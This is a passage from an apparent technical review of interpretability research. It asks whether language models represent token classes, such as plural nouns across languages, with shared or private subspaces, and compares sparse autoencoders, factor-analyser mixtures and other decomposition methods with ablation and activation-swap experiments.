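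The test's documents contain only four-word sentences about a handful of objects, and the decoders predicted the topic counter correctly only 40 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The results show that approximate factoring can occur in a model trained on real language. They are not evidence about the model's embeddings, because the counters are properties of a position in a text rather than of a token.

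### Factored inputs without compositional behaviour

Even if a model's embeddings are factored, its later layers may not use that structure. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained networks to draw a blurred dot at a given position. The networks received the horizontal and vertical coordinates through separate sets of neurons, so the input was perfectly factored. The training images covered every horizontal and every vertical coordinate, but none had a dot in a square region in the middle.

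When asked for a dot in the missing region, the networks typically drew several dots in the wrong places. Liang and colleagues found that the outputs resembled training images with the right horizontal position laid over training images with the right vertical position. The networks had memorised examples and were blending them. Measurements of each layer showed that the two coordinates were separate at the input but became increasingly mixed in later layers.

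It helped to add a penalty that pushed the network to build its internal image of each coordinate from a few simple patterns. It also helped to add training images of single stripes, each showing only one coordinate. With the stripes, the number of training images needed for accurate positions grew in proportion to the width of the image, rather than with the cube of the width as it did with dots alone.

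This doesn't contradict Shai and colleagues, who trained their models on every combination of symbols and never tested new ones. Testing new combinations at the level of embeddings would have been difficult, because a token that is absent from training keeps roughly its random starting vector. Liang and colleagues' networks are also small and draw images, so transformers trained on language may not behave the same way. Still, their result means that a factored embedding matrix is weak evidence about what the rest of a model does. A model could have a shared direction for plural in its embeddings and still process French plurals as memorised special cases.

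### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise a more general challenge in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They propose that standard training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. "Fractured" means a network stores one concept several times, in disconnected pieces that it uses in different contexts. "Entangled" means pieces that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which the network stores each concept once and keeps it separate from the others.

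Their main evidence comes from networks that each produce a single image. Each one takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred these networks over many generations by choosing images they liked, and one result was a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered form. They then gave a second network the same layers but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the skull.

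The two images look identical, but the networks build them differently. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, whereas in the trained network the two halves of the image become symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions. The difference remained when Kumar and colleagues looked along principal directions instead of individual neurons, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions, so it is unlikely to result from the choice of coordinates.

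The skull networks show that identical outputs don't guarantee similar representations, but they are weaker evidence that language models are fractured. The trained network saw every pixel of one image, so learning that the halves match would not have helped it. In Shai and colleagues' data, by contrast, the same five parts recur in every sequence, and tracking them separately is the most efficient way to predict the next token. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn symmetry as a single rule, or might become more fractured.

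They also point to inconsistent behaviour in language models. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, though Kumar and colleagues argue that the underlying fracture might remain. This makes the behavioural evidence one-sided, because it can support their hypothesis but not count against it. They also report that GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. However, these tasks differ in more than their content, because replacing "I" with "you" creates pressure to change "am" as well, while a list of numbers has no grammar to preserve.

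For token classes, the hypothesis describes a model that is neither atomic nor compositional. A fractured model would have one plural direction for animals and another for tools. If the model were also entangled, these directions would not be at right angles to each other or to the directions for unrelated properties. The overlap between class subspaces could make such a model look compositional, as with Thorpe's dense code, but the interaction would show that it is not.

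## Searching for the parts without labels

When nobody knows which properties a model uses, a researcher can run an algorithm to find candidate directions or subspaces, then check which token classes use them. But every such algorithm relies on an assumption about how classes share directions or subspaces, and the wrong assumption can make a compositional model look atomic.

### Sparse autoencoders

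A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector x by

x̂ = b + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where b is a fixed vector and each a is a direction of length 1. The list of m directions is the *dictionary*, which usually has far more entries than the space has dimensions. A small network, the encoder, computes the strengths z from x. The strengths are never negative, and most of them are zero. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and b to minimise

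‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many directions at once. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each input. The researcher chooses the dictionary size m and either λ or k.

After training, the researcher can list the directions active for each class. A direction that is active for plural nouns in ten languages supports the compositional answer, while one that is active only for Finnish plurals looks private. However, the penalty can create directions that look private even when the model has no private directions.

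### Why one compound can be cheaper than two parts

If a model represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), a blue square is (1, 1). An autoencoder that has learned the two parts needs a strength of 1 for each, for a total of 2. An autoencoder with a single compound direction, (0.71, 0.71), needs a strength of only 1.41. Both reconstruct the blue square exactly, but the penalty on total strength is 29 percent smaller for the compound. If the autoencoder instead limits the number of active directions, the compound uses one direction rather than two.

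The compound also takes up a dictionary entry that might otherwise go to a rare feature. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the dictionary already contains "blue" and "square" and has one free entry. Adding the compound lowers the loss by 0.107 for every blue square. Adding a missing feature of strength 1, at right angles to the others, lowers the loss by 0.81 each time it occurs. If one input in ten is a blue square, adding the compound lowers the average loss more unless the missing feature occurs in more than 1.3 percent of inputs. Common compounds can therefore displace rare features, which is a particular problem for anyone studying small classes.

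A compound direction also replaces the directions for its parts. Once the dictionary contains "blue square", the sparsest description of a blue square leaves "blue" and "square" at zero, so the direction for "blue" is active for every blue shape except squares. In the same way, a direction for "plural" might be inactive for French nouns because a direction for "French plural noun" has replaced it. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the embeddings represent the French plural separately from the plural in other languages.

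### Taking learned directions apart

Leask and colleagues looked for compounds by training a second autoencoder, a *meta-autoencoder*, on the directions a first one had learned. The first learned 49,152 directions from activations in a middle layer of GPT-2 Small. The second learned 2,304 directions and used an average of four to rebuild each direction of the first.

The direction for Einstein contained parts for science, Germany and famous people, and also for space, for electricity and energy, and for words beginning with a capital E. The direction for Paris split into French city names, capital cities, Romance languages and words ending in an "-us" sound. In a related test on dictionaries of several sizes, a direction for "talk" had only one part in a dictionary of 24,576 directions. In the dictionary of 49,152, seven narrower directions replaced it, combining that part with others.

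These parts are shared, since "Germany" also helps to rebuild directions unrelated to Einstein. But a small dictionary must reuse its entries to describe a large one, whether or not the directions it describes are compounds. The reconstruction is also only approximate, and an autoencoder with 3,072 directions trained on the activations themselves learned similar parts for Einstein. The meta-autoencoder may therefore have learned broader features rather than more basic ones.

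Reconstruction accuracy helps distinguish these possibilities. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5 percent of a random vector's squared length. A meta-autoencoder that captures far more has found real common structure, although a single direction shared across the whole dictionary could account for some of it.

### Do larger dictionaries recover the parts?

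Peng and colleagues argue that scaling up dictionaries should eventually reduce their tendency to favour compounds. According to their *recovery principle*, a dictionary too small to hold every atom will learn the most common ones, and a larger dictionary will keep these and add rarer ones. The principle requires that the autoencoder can use as many directions per input as the true description needs. If the limit is lower, compounds are still worthwhile.

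They tested this on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They used 90 million texts and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* lists the predictions as follows, here with the results from Peng and colleagues:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger dictionaries keep the features of smaller ones | About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one |
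| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | 26 to 59% of directions matched, compared with a median of 1% for principal components |
| Large dictionaries contain both broad and narrow features | For word prefixes, cities and species, recovery was best at 65,536 or 131,072 directions at every level |
| Dictionaries for different models share features | About 11,000 of 131,072 features matched closely, and 27,000 loosely |

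The first result is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries only divide every feature into narrower ones. The second is limited evidence because principal components are a weak baseline. When several components explain similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into quite different directions. Groups of similar texts could also recur across datasets without being parts of anything. The fourth result covers only 8 percent of features at the stricter threshold.

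As evidence on the third prediction, the table shows how often the direction that best matched "begins with a" was active for tokens with four narrower prefixes.

| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The smallest dictionary has one direction for the whole family. The dictionary with 2,048 directions instead has separate ones for "ab", "ap" and "as", each a compound that includes some of the direction for "a". Peng and colleagues call these compounds "molecules". The largest dictionary has both the broad direction and the narrow ones. The dip disappeared when the team allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active directions as the largest, so a tight limit on active directions may matter more than dictionary size.

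The angles between learned directions can differ between dictionaries trained on the same model. Among the directions for prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine was 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 entries and 0.008 in the one of 131,072. Compounds that contain the same part point in similar directions, so overlap between learned directions may come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

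Even if the theory is right, an autoencoder can miss rare features. The principle guarantees recovery only for atoms whose frequency exceeds a multiple of the combined frequency of the atoms that don't fit into the dictionary. If frequency falls as 1/rank², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. Peng and colleagues recovered many more in simulations, but common features were also more likely to persist in their experiments. A rare class could therefore appear to have only shared directions because the autoencoder has not yet learned the directions unique to that class.

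Missing features make rare classes look shared, the opposite of the bias from compounds, which make common combinations look private. Together, the two biases could make small classes seem to lie inside large ones even in a model where class size makes no difference.

The proof that the atoms are unique doesn't apply to token embeddings. It assumes that the atoms' strengths vary freely, so that one input might be strongly blue and slightly square while another is the reverse. But a vocabulary is a finite list of vectors, so a dictionary with one direction per token always describes it exactly, with a single active direction for each token.

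### Atoms that reconstruct almost everything

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, propose a different theory. Their atoms must satisfy three conditions. Every activation has to be a sum of atoms with non-negative strengths, at most K atoms may be active at once, and the atoms have to be nearly at right angles to each other. They measure the angles after rescaling the space with

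S = (DDᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of D are the atoms. In practice they estimate the rescaling from activations. Like the whitening in Park and colleagues' causal inner product, it removes the effect of dominant directions.

Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms after rescaling. If

μ < 1/(2K − 1)

then no activation has two different descriptions with K atoms or fewer. Two descriptions of one vector would differ by a combination of at most 2K atoms that adds up to zero, and atoms this close to orthogonal can't cancel each other out. With eight active atoms, μ has to be below 1/15, or about 0.067.

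Hu and colleagues also showed that an autoencoder can separate active atoms from interference by setting every strength below a threshold to zero, provided the weakest active atom is strong enough relative to the strongest. They showed that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

They scored three kinds of unit for faithfulness and stability on activations for the names of people, places and things. Faithfulness is the share of variance that the units reconstruct. Stability is the largest share q for which the condition above still holds when μ and K are replaced by the q-th quantiles of the cosines and activations, respectively.

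| Unit | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Features from public sparse autoencoders | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Atoms | 99.9% | 99.85% |

The comparison with public autoencoders is uneven, because those were trained on running text, while Hu and colleagues trained theirs on names. The larger problem is that their dictionary for Gemma2-2B had 36,864 directions, but the list of names had only about 20,000 entries. An autoencoder with more directions than inputs can reconstruct everything by giving each input its own direction.

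The trained autoencoders didn't go quite that far. In one run, an activation used about eight directions on average, so a direction would respond to only four or five of the 20,000 names. Some of these groups make sense. One direction in Gemma2-9B responded to "Honolulu", "aloha", "Mauna Kea" and two former mayors of Honolulu. Others look arbitrary. A direction in Gemma2-2B responded to Beijing, the Finnish municipality Siikainen, the film *36 China Town* and the software executive Jim Allchin.

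Hu and colleagues found that they needed larger dictionaries to reconstruct activations accurately as the number of activations grew. They attribute this to more data containing more atoms, but memorisation would have the same effect. If a model builds its activations from a fixed stock of parts, the required dictionary size should level off, and new names should be as easy to reconstruct as old ones. The simplest test would be to try the dictionary on names left out of its training.

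The stability score doesn't resolve this either. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, about 99.9 percent of pairs of random directions have cosines below 0.067, so a high score mainly shows that few directions are active at once. A dictionary with a direction for each of the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes would score perfectly on both measures, because it needs only one direction to reconstruct each coloured shape, and for K = 1 the condition only requires that no two directions be parallel. The theorem concerns whether a vector has a unique description in a given dictionary, so it can't show that the dictionary is the right one.

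### Does stable recovery show that a feature is irreducible?

Stability, as Peng and colleagues define it, is stronger evidence because it involves comparing different dictionaries. A direction that reappears across dictionaries is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it can still be a compound.

The threshold for a match is a cosine of 0.7. The compound (0.71, 0.71) has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so a part in one dictionary could count as matching a compound in another. Stricter thresholds are therefore more informative.

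The recovery principle assumes that each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others. If two parts always occur together, such as a language and its alphabet, even a very large dictionary will not separate them, and their compound can be perfectly stable. Training on different datasets helps only if at least one dataset contains one part without the other.

Even a correctly recovered feature may not have a definite direction. Suppose "animal" is always active when "dog" is, and that their directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). With strengths z and w, the vector for a dog is

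z(1, 0) + w(0.6, 0.8) = (z + 0.6w)(1, 0) + w(0, 0.8)

The right-hand side describes the same vector with a dog direction at right angles to the animal direction. Both descriptions are equally sparse, and their features are active for the same inputs. Peng and colleagues prove that large dictionaries recover which inputs activate broad and narrow features, but the angle between those features is partly arbitrary, so it can't show whether the directions for dogs overlap those for animals in general.

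A direction's stability may also depend on its surroundings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that crowding by neighbouring features predicts which features are stable. So an irreducible feature in a crowded region might be unstable, and a compound in an empty region might recur in every run.

To test whether a direction is irreducible, a researcher can collect inputs that contain one suspected part without the other, add them to the training data and retrain the autoencoder. If the direction is a compound, it should split into its parts, provided the autoencoder may use enough directions at once. For example, if a direction combines the Greek language with its alphabet, the researcher could add Greek text written in Latin letters.

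*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* notes that much of the theory about recovering true factors assumes data generated from sparse factors, and that there is no clear account of what makes an autoencoder extract a particular concept from real data.

### There may be no complete list

All this assumes that the model has a definite list of parts, which some researchers doubt. A chess program can consistently choose one move over another without storing the relevant rule as a direction, because the choice may come from the combined effect of many small computations. Some directions may also be like a loop counter, which the program needs but which corresponds to nothing in its input or output. A researcher who labels directions by the texts that activate them would struggle to recognise such a direction.

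Finding more directions doesn't answer this objection, since a large enough dictionary can have a separate entry for every data point. The objection is weaker for embeddings, which the model stores rather than computes. But later layers may compute part of speech from context. If so, the lack of a noun part in the embeddings wouldn't be evidence about whether nouns share directions with verbs.

### Neighbour distance minimisation

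A class subspace usually has several dimensions, so it makes sense to look for whole subspaces instead of assembling them from single directions. Huang and Hahn (2025) do this in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* by rotating the space and splitting its coordinates into blocks. They look for the rotation that brings each point as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each block.

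A small example shows why this might work. Suppose a red circle is at (1, 1), a red square at (1, 0), a blue circle at (0, 1) and a blue square at (0, 0). Along the first coordinate, each point coincides with the other point of the same colour, so its distance to its nearest neighbour is zero. The same is true of the second coordinate and shape. After a 45-degree rotation, two of the four points are 0.71 from their nearest neighbour along each new coordinate. The distances are therefore smallest when each coordinate holds one property.

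The number and size of the blocks are unknown, so the method begins with small blocks of equal size. While training the rotation, it regularly estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which measures how much information one block gives about the other. It divides this estimate by the pair's combined number of dimensions and merges the blocks if the result is above a threshold. Training ends when no pair exceeds the threshold.

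Huang and Hahn first tested the method on a toy network that compressed 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. The network placed the groups in orthogonal subspaces, and the method found these subspaces without access to the features. It returned two six-dimensional blocks, although each group used only five dimensions. Together, the blocks have to fill the whole space, so their sizes can overstate how many dimensions a property needs.

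Five tests in GPT-2 Small used mechanisms that earlier research had identified. Each test swapped one block at a time between inputs and measured how concentrated the effect was, with 0 meaning it was spread equally over all blocks. The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five baselines and 0.21 for a random rotation. The blocks therefore correspond to something the model uses, at least in these cases.

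However, the method cannot measure overlap between blocks. It keeps them all at right angles, so the overlap between any two is zero whatever the model has learned. If language and topic share some directions, as the planes for the two counters did in Zhang and Marin-Llobet's experiment, the method must either assign those directions to one block or merge the blocks.

The orthogonal blocks are also meant to capture properties rather than classes. In a compositional model where language and part of speech vary independently, their subspaces share no information, so the method keeps them separate. Private subspaces for nouns and verbs are dependent, because a token with a non-zero vector in one must have a zero vector in the other. If nouns and verbs are equally common, the two subspaces share one bit of information. With 20 dimensions each, that is 0.025 bits per dimension across all 40. Whether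 the method merges the private subspaces then depends on the threshold, so a single large block is no evidence that nouns and verbs share directions.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, make nearly the opposite assumption. They divide the activation space into regions and give each region its own centre and its own subspace, with no requirement that subspaces be orthogonal. The model of the data is

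p(x) = Σ πᵣ N(x | μᵣ, WᵣWᵣᵀ + Ψ)

where N is a normal distribution, πᵣ is the share of activations that belong to region r, and μᵣ is the region's centre. The columns of Wᵣ span its subspace, and Ψ accounts for independent noise in each coordinate. Training maximises the probability of the observed activations.

The procedure chooses initial centres by ordinary clustering, then adjusts the centres, subspaces, shares and noise together by gradient descent. It gives each activation a probability of belonging to each region and coordinates within that region. Rotating the columns of Wᵣ does not change the formula, so only the subspace they span is meaningful.

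Shafran and colleagues trained such mixtures on 100 million activations from each of several layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions of ten dimensions each. Some regions covered a broad theme such as films, and their subspaces separated genres. Others covered a single word, such as "National", and their subspaces captured how its use varied with context. As the number of regions increased, most of Gemma's became narrow, while most of Llama's remained broad even at 32,000. The same number of regions can therefore produce groups close to token classes in one model and much finer groups in another. In tests that changed activations, the mixtures were better than sparse autoencoders at locating concepts and usually better at steering the model's output.

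Since each region has its own subspace, a researcher can compute the overlap between regions. Two unrelated ten-dimensional subspaces in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions overlap by about 0.002, so even a modest overlap would stand out, although dominant directions can also produce overlap. But the objective doesn't reward regions for sharing directions. If the model has one direction for "plural", the method has to estimate it separately from each region's data, and estimation error will make the results differ. This biases the method towards finding separate subspaces, especially for regions with little data.

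A region's subspace also differs from a class subspace. If the nouns occupy 50 regions, much of the variation among nouns lies in the differences between the 50 centres, and no region's subspace has to contain those differences. The researcher would need to pool the regions before comparing nouns with verbs. Embeddings also provide only one vector per token, so dividing a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens into 1,000 regions leaves an average of only 32 vectors from which to estimate each region's centre and ten directions.

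### Block-sparse featurizers

A block-sparse featurizer is a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary consists of small subspaces, or blocks, instead of single directions. It approximates a vector by

x̂ = b + A₁z₁ + A₂z₂ + … + A_Gz_G

where the columns of each A span one block and each z is now a short list of coordinates. The penalty applies to the length of each list, ‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + … , or the method limits the number of active blocks. The researcher fixes the number and width of the blocks. For each input, the encoder computes the coordinates in every block, most blocks drop to zero, and training adjusts the rest to reduce the reconstruction error.

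Searching for blocks of directions can help with the days of the week, which Engels and colleagues found arranged in a circle. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can get its lowest penalty by describing the circle with seven directions, one for each day, which hides that the days lie in a plane. A block of two directions covers all seven days at the same penalty. Peng and colleagues reply that curved structures don't require special blocks, since ordinary features produce them if their strengths are correlated. In their experiments, small sets of single features were enough to recover the structure of dates and colours.

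Several blocks can be active at once, and blocks needn't be orthogonal, so the method can find both shared and private subspaces. But it has its own version of the compound problem. Suppose colour and shape each need two dimensions and each contributes a vector of length 1. Two separate blocks have a penalty of 2, while one block of width four has a penalty of 1.41. If the blocks are wide enough, the dictionary with the lowest penalty may have one block for all nouns and another for all verbs, because each token then needs only one block. The result would look atomic even if the model represented "plural" the same way in both classes. Repeating the analysis with narrower blocks should show whether the noun block divides into parts that verbs also use.

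### Which method can detect what

Each of these methods favors either the atomic or the compositional answer, so a finding is most convincing when it goes against its method's bias.

| Method | Private directions | Shared directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Can find them, but compounds look the same, and it may miss those of rare classes | Can find them, most reliably if many directions may be active at once |
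| Neighbour distance minimisation | May merge them, because classes exclude each other | Can find properties that vary independently, but not partial overlap |
| Mixture of factor analysers | Can find them, but noise also makes regions look private | Only by comparing regions afterwards |
| Block-sparse featurizer | Can find them, but wide blocks favour them | Can find them if the blocks are narrow enough |

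A sparse autoencoder can often achieve a lower loss with compound directions, such as one for French plurals, than with shared ones. If it still finds one plural direction active across ten languages, that is fairly strong evidence of sharing in common classes. Finding ten separate plural directions is much weaker evidence for the atomic answer. Similarly, high overlap between the regions of a mixture is more informative than low overlap.

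Before relying on any of these methods, a researcher can test it on two artificial vocabularies whose structure is known. In one, each token's vector is the sum of a language part, a part-of-speech part and a part for the individual word. In the other, every combination of language and part of speech has its own subspace. Both should have the same number of tokens, the same frequencies and, as nearly as possible, the same spread of variance as the real embeddings. If the method reports private subspaces in both vocabularies, finding them in the real embeddings is not evidence that they exist. Making some combinations a hundred times rarer than others also shows how the method handles small classes, because their true overlap with large ones is known.

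## Checking whether the model uses the subspace

A subspace can describe a class of tokens well and still play no part in what the model computes. *Amnesic Probing (2020)* reports such a case in BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. BERT's activations contained information about where phrases begin and end, but the model's accuracy was just over 94 percent both before and after its removal. To find out whether a model uses a subspace, a researcher has to change the subspace's contents and see how that affects the output.

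### Removing and swapping

Let h be an activation, and let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. Removing the subspace means replacing h with

h − UUᵀh

The term UUᵀh is the part of h inside the subspace. Subtracting it from h also removes any part of the class average that lies there. To remove only the differences between members, the researcher can instead compute h − UUᵀ(h − μ), where μ is the class average.

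Swapping uses two inputs, with activations h₁ and h₂. The model processes the first input, but the researcher replaces h₁ with

h₁ + UUᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

A swap replaces the part of one input's activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from a second input, and leaves the rest unchanged. A successful swap is stronger evidence that the model uses the subspace than a drop in performance after removing it, because the swap has to produce a particular new output.

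### Two classes that share one direction

Suppose each activation has three numbers. For nouns, the first is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the second is 1 for people and −1 for things. Verbs use the first number in the same way, but their second number is always 0. Neither class uses the third number. If each pair of values is equally common, a model that loses one of these distinctions will get it right only half the time, by chance.

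| Direction removed | Nouns: singular or plural | Nouns: person or thing | Verbs: singular or plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First (shared) | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Second (private to nouns) | 100% | 50% | 100% |

In an atomic version, verbs would store singular and plural in the third number, so removing the first direction would harm only nouns. Copying numbers between words also distinguishes the shared version from the atomic one. In the shared version, copying the first number of a plural verb into a singular noun makes the noun plural. In the atomic version, the verb's first number is 0, so the noun ends up neither singular nor plural.

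Removing a larger class's subspace can affect a class with few directions more than the reverse, even though the direction they share is the same. For example, the nouns' subspace is a plane that contains the verbs' line. Removing the plane erases everything that distinguishes one verb from another, while removing the line erases only one of the nouns' two distinctions.

### Comparing with a random subspace

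Removing any subspace may do some damage, so the first control is to remove a random one with the same number of dimensions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed information about 45 fine-grained parts of speech from BERT. They used an older method, which repeatedly trains classifiers and removes the directions they use, to remove 765 directions, and accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1 to 14.6 percent. Removing 765 random directions instead reduced accuracy to 4.9 percent, so the first drop was no evidence that BERT uses part of speech.

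Removing only the directions that separate the class averages gave a clearer result. Accuracy fell to 65.4 percent, compared with 93.9 percent after removing 45 random directions, so BERT does use part of speech. But this is weak evidence about whether nouns and verbs have their own subspaces, because a class subspace leaves out differences between class averages.

A random subspace is also a weak control, because it usually holds much less of an activation than a subspace fitted to the data, so removing it changes the activation less. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, instead altered activations by equal amounts along either three principal components closely related to a task or three weakly related ones. In Pythia-12B, changes along the closely related components altered the answer in every trial, while changes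 along the weakly related ones altered it in 10 to 25 percent. The difference was much smaller when Gemma 3 27B had to match products to companies, where the figures were 9 and 6 percent.

### Damage to other classes and to general prediction

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure specificity in a way that also suits token classes:

specificity of A = damage to A from removing A's own part − average damage to A from removing the others' parts

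In one study, researchers removed the components that each of six tasks relied on most. When they removed attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the two main building blocks of a transformer layer), the damage had an average specificity to the targeted task of only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they chose the components. Removing single neurons did much more specific damage. Tasks can therefore seem to share components when the removed pieces are large, even if they seem separate when the pieces are small. The same may be true of subspaces, so a removal is worth repeating with different numbers of directions.

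Damage can also differ between classes because some depend more on the removed information. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed the differences between 12 broad parts of speech, accuracy fell from 88 to 21 percent for determiners but only from 54 to 49 percent for nouns. This is probably because there are far fewer determiners than nouns, so knowing that a word is a determiner narrows the choices much more. However, the samples were small, and the percentages for determiners are consistent with a sample of just 34 words.

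For general prediction, the usual measure is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is a token's original probability, q is its new one, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change. In *Logical subspace in LLMs (2026)*, removing a subspace for logical inference reduced accuracy on syllogisms to chance but left the divergence close to zero. Keeping only that subspace preserved performance on logic but impaired it on most other tasks.

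For a small class, a low average divergence is weak evidence that removing a subspace did no harm. If the class accounts for one token in a thousand, a divergence of 5 wherever one of its tokens comes next adds only 0.005 to the average. Researchers should report the divergence for each class separately.

### Private and shared patterns in real models

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers (2026)* reports that the model relies on largely separate subspaces for tasks seen in training and unfamiliar tasks. Removing a subspace for the tasks seen in training worsened predictions on those tasks but had little effect on unfamiliar ones. Removing a second subspace, at right angles to the first, eliminated most of what the model had gained from context on unfamiliar tasks and barely affected the familiar ones. Removing random subspaces of the same size had almost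 no effect.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find directions for properties such as number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Many of these directions were active in several languages. When the team removed only the multilingual ones, classifiers for these properties fell to near chance across languages, which should not have happened if each language had its own private directions. Classifiers measure what information is left, not what the model does with it, but the team could also use the directions to change the grammar of the models' translations.

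### Separating meaning from spelling

Attention heads are components that move information from one position in a text to another. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words and heads that copy single tokens. To find the first kind, they ran a model on a text that repeats a multi-token word, such as "waxwing". They took one head's output from the position just before the word reappeared and inserted it into a run without the repetition. If this raised the probability of the word's *second* token once the first was in place, the head was probably carrying the whole word. To find heads that copy single tokens, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the next one.

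In Llama-2-7b, replacing the word-copying heads' outputs with their averages made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. When the same was done to the token-copying heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 of these heads disabled, it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat.

The team also took the outputs of the word-copying heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. The heads carry a meaning that works in either Italian or Chinese, as the compositional answer predicts.

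Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the same heads to isolate meaning and spelling within an activation. Each head has a matrix V that reads from the activation and a matrix O that writes the result back, so the product OV picks out what the head copies. They added up these products for the 80 strongest word-copying heads:

L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

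Feucht, Wallace and Bau multiplied the activations of individual words by L and tested analogies, such as whether Athens − Greece + China is closest to Beijing. This gave the right word up to 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the original activations. A second matrix, built from token-copying heads, worked well for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. It scored around 80 percent on these, compared with around 30 percent for the original activations.

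Either matrix worked for plural nouns, but only the spelling matrix worked for changing "search" to "searches". The noun ending "-s" and the verb ending "-s" may therefore share directions for spelling but not for meaning.

Both matrices have full rank, so neither strictly projects onto a subspace. Reducing them to rank 256, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, did not lower the scores, so a much smaller space is enough. The scores don't show whether the spaces for meaning and spelling are at right angles, and vector arithmetic doesn't change what the model does. The evidence that the model uses the two kinds of information separately comes from disabling the heads.

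### One way of adding for numbers, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums. For each task separately, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to train subspaces of up to 16 dimensions so that swapping their contents changed the answer as intended. The subspaces for the answer overlapped across tasks much more than random subspaces would, particularly around layers 16 to 20 of 32.

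The researchers then swapped the contents of the shared subspace between tasks to test whether the model uses it. When they put the contents from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, the model tended to answer "February", the 14th month counting from the start of January. Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Moving the contents from "six months after August" into a sum produced 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps from months into sums gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60 percent of the time and never produced a month. If each task had its own separate directions, contents from another task would have had no effect on later layers.

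The evidence is weaker for weekdays because the predictions fit only if Monday counts as 5, and the researchers chose that numbering after seeing the results of other swaps.

They also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the layer, that write strongly to the answer subspace for addition. The table shows accuracy after switching off either these neurons or all the others in the layer. For the first three tasks, it includes only questions that count forward by at most one full cycle.

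| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 left on | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

All four tasks depend on the same few neurons, though the table doesn't show whether other abilities depend on them too.

The model does not do this addition in the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found. The circle was present at the weekday's position, but probes could not reliably find it at the end of the question, where the model adds, until layers 22 to 25. In the embeddings, weekdays and numbers lined up only noisily, so classes can share directions in the middle of a model without clearly sharing them in its embeddings.

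### Do rare constructions borrow from frequent ones?

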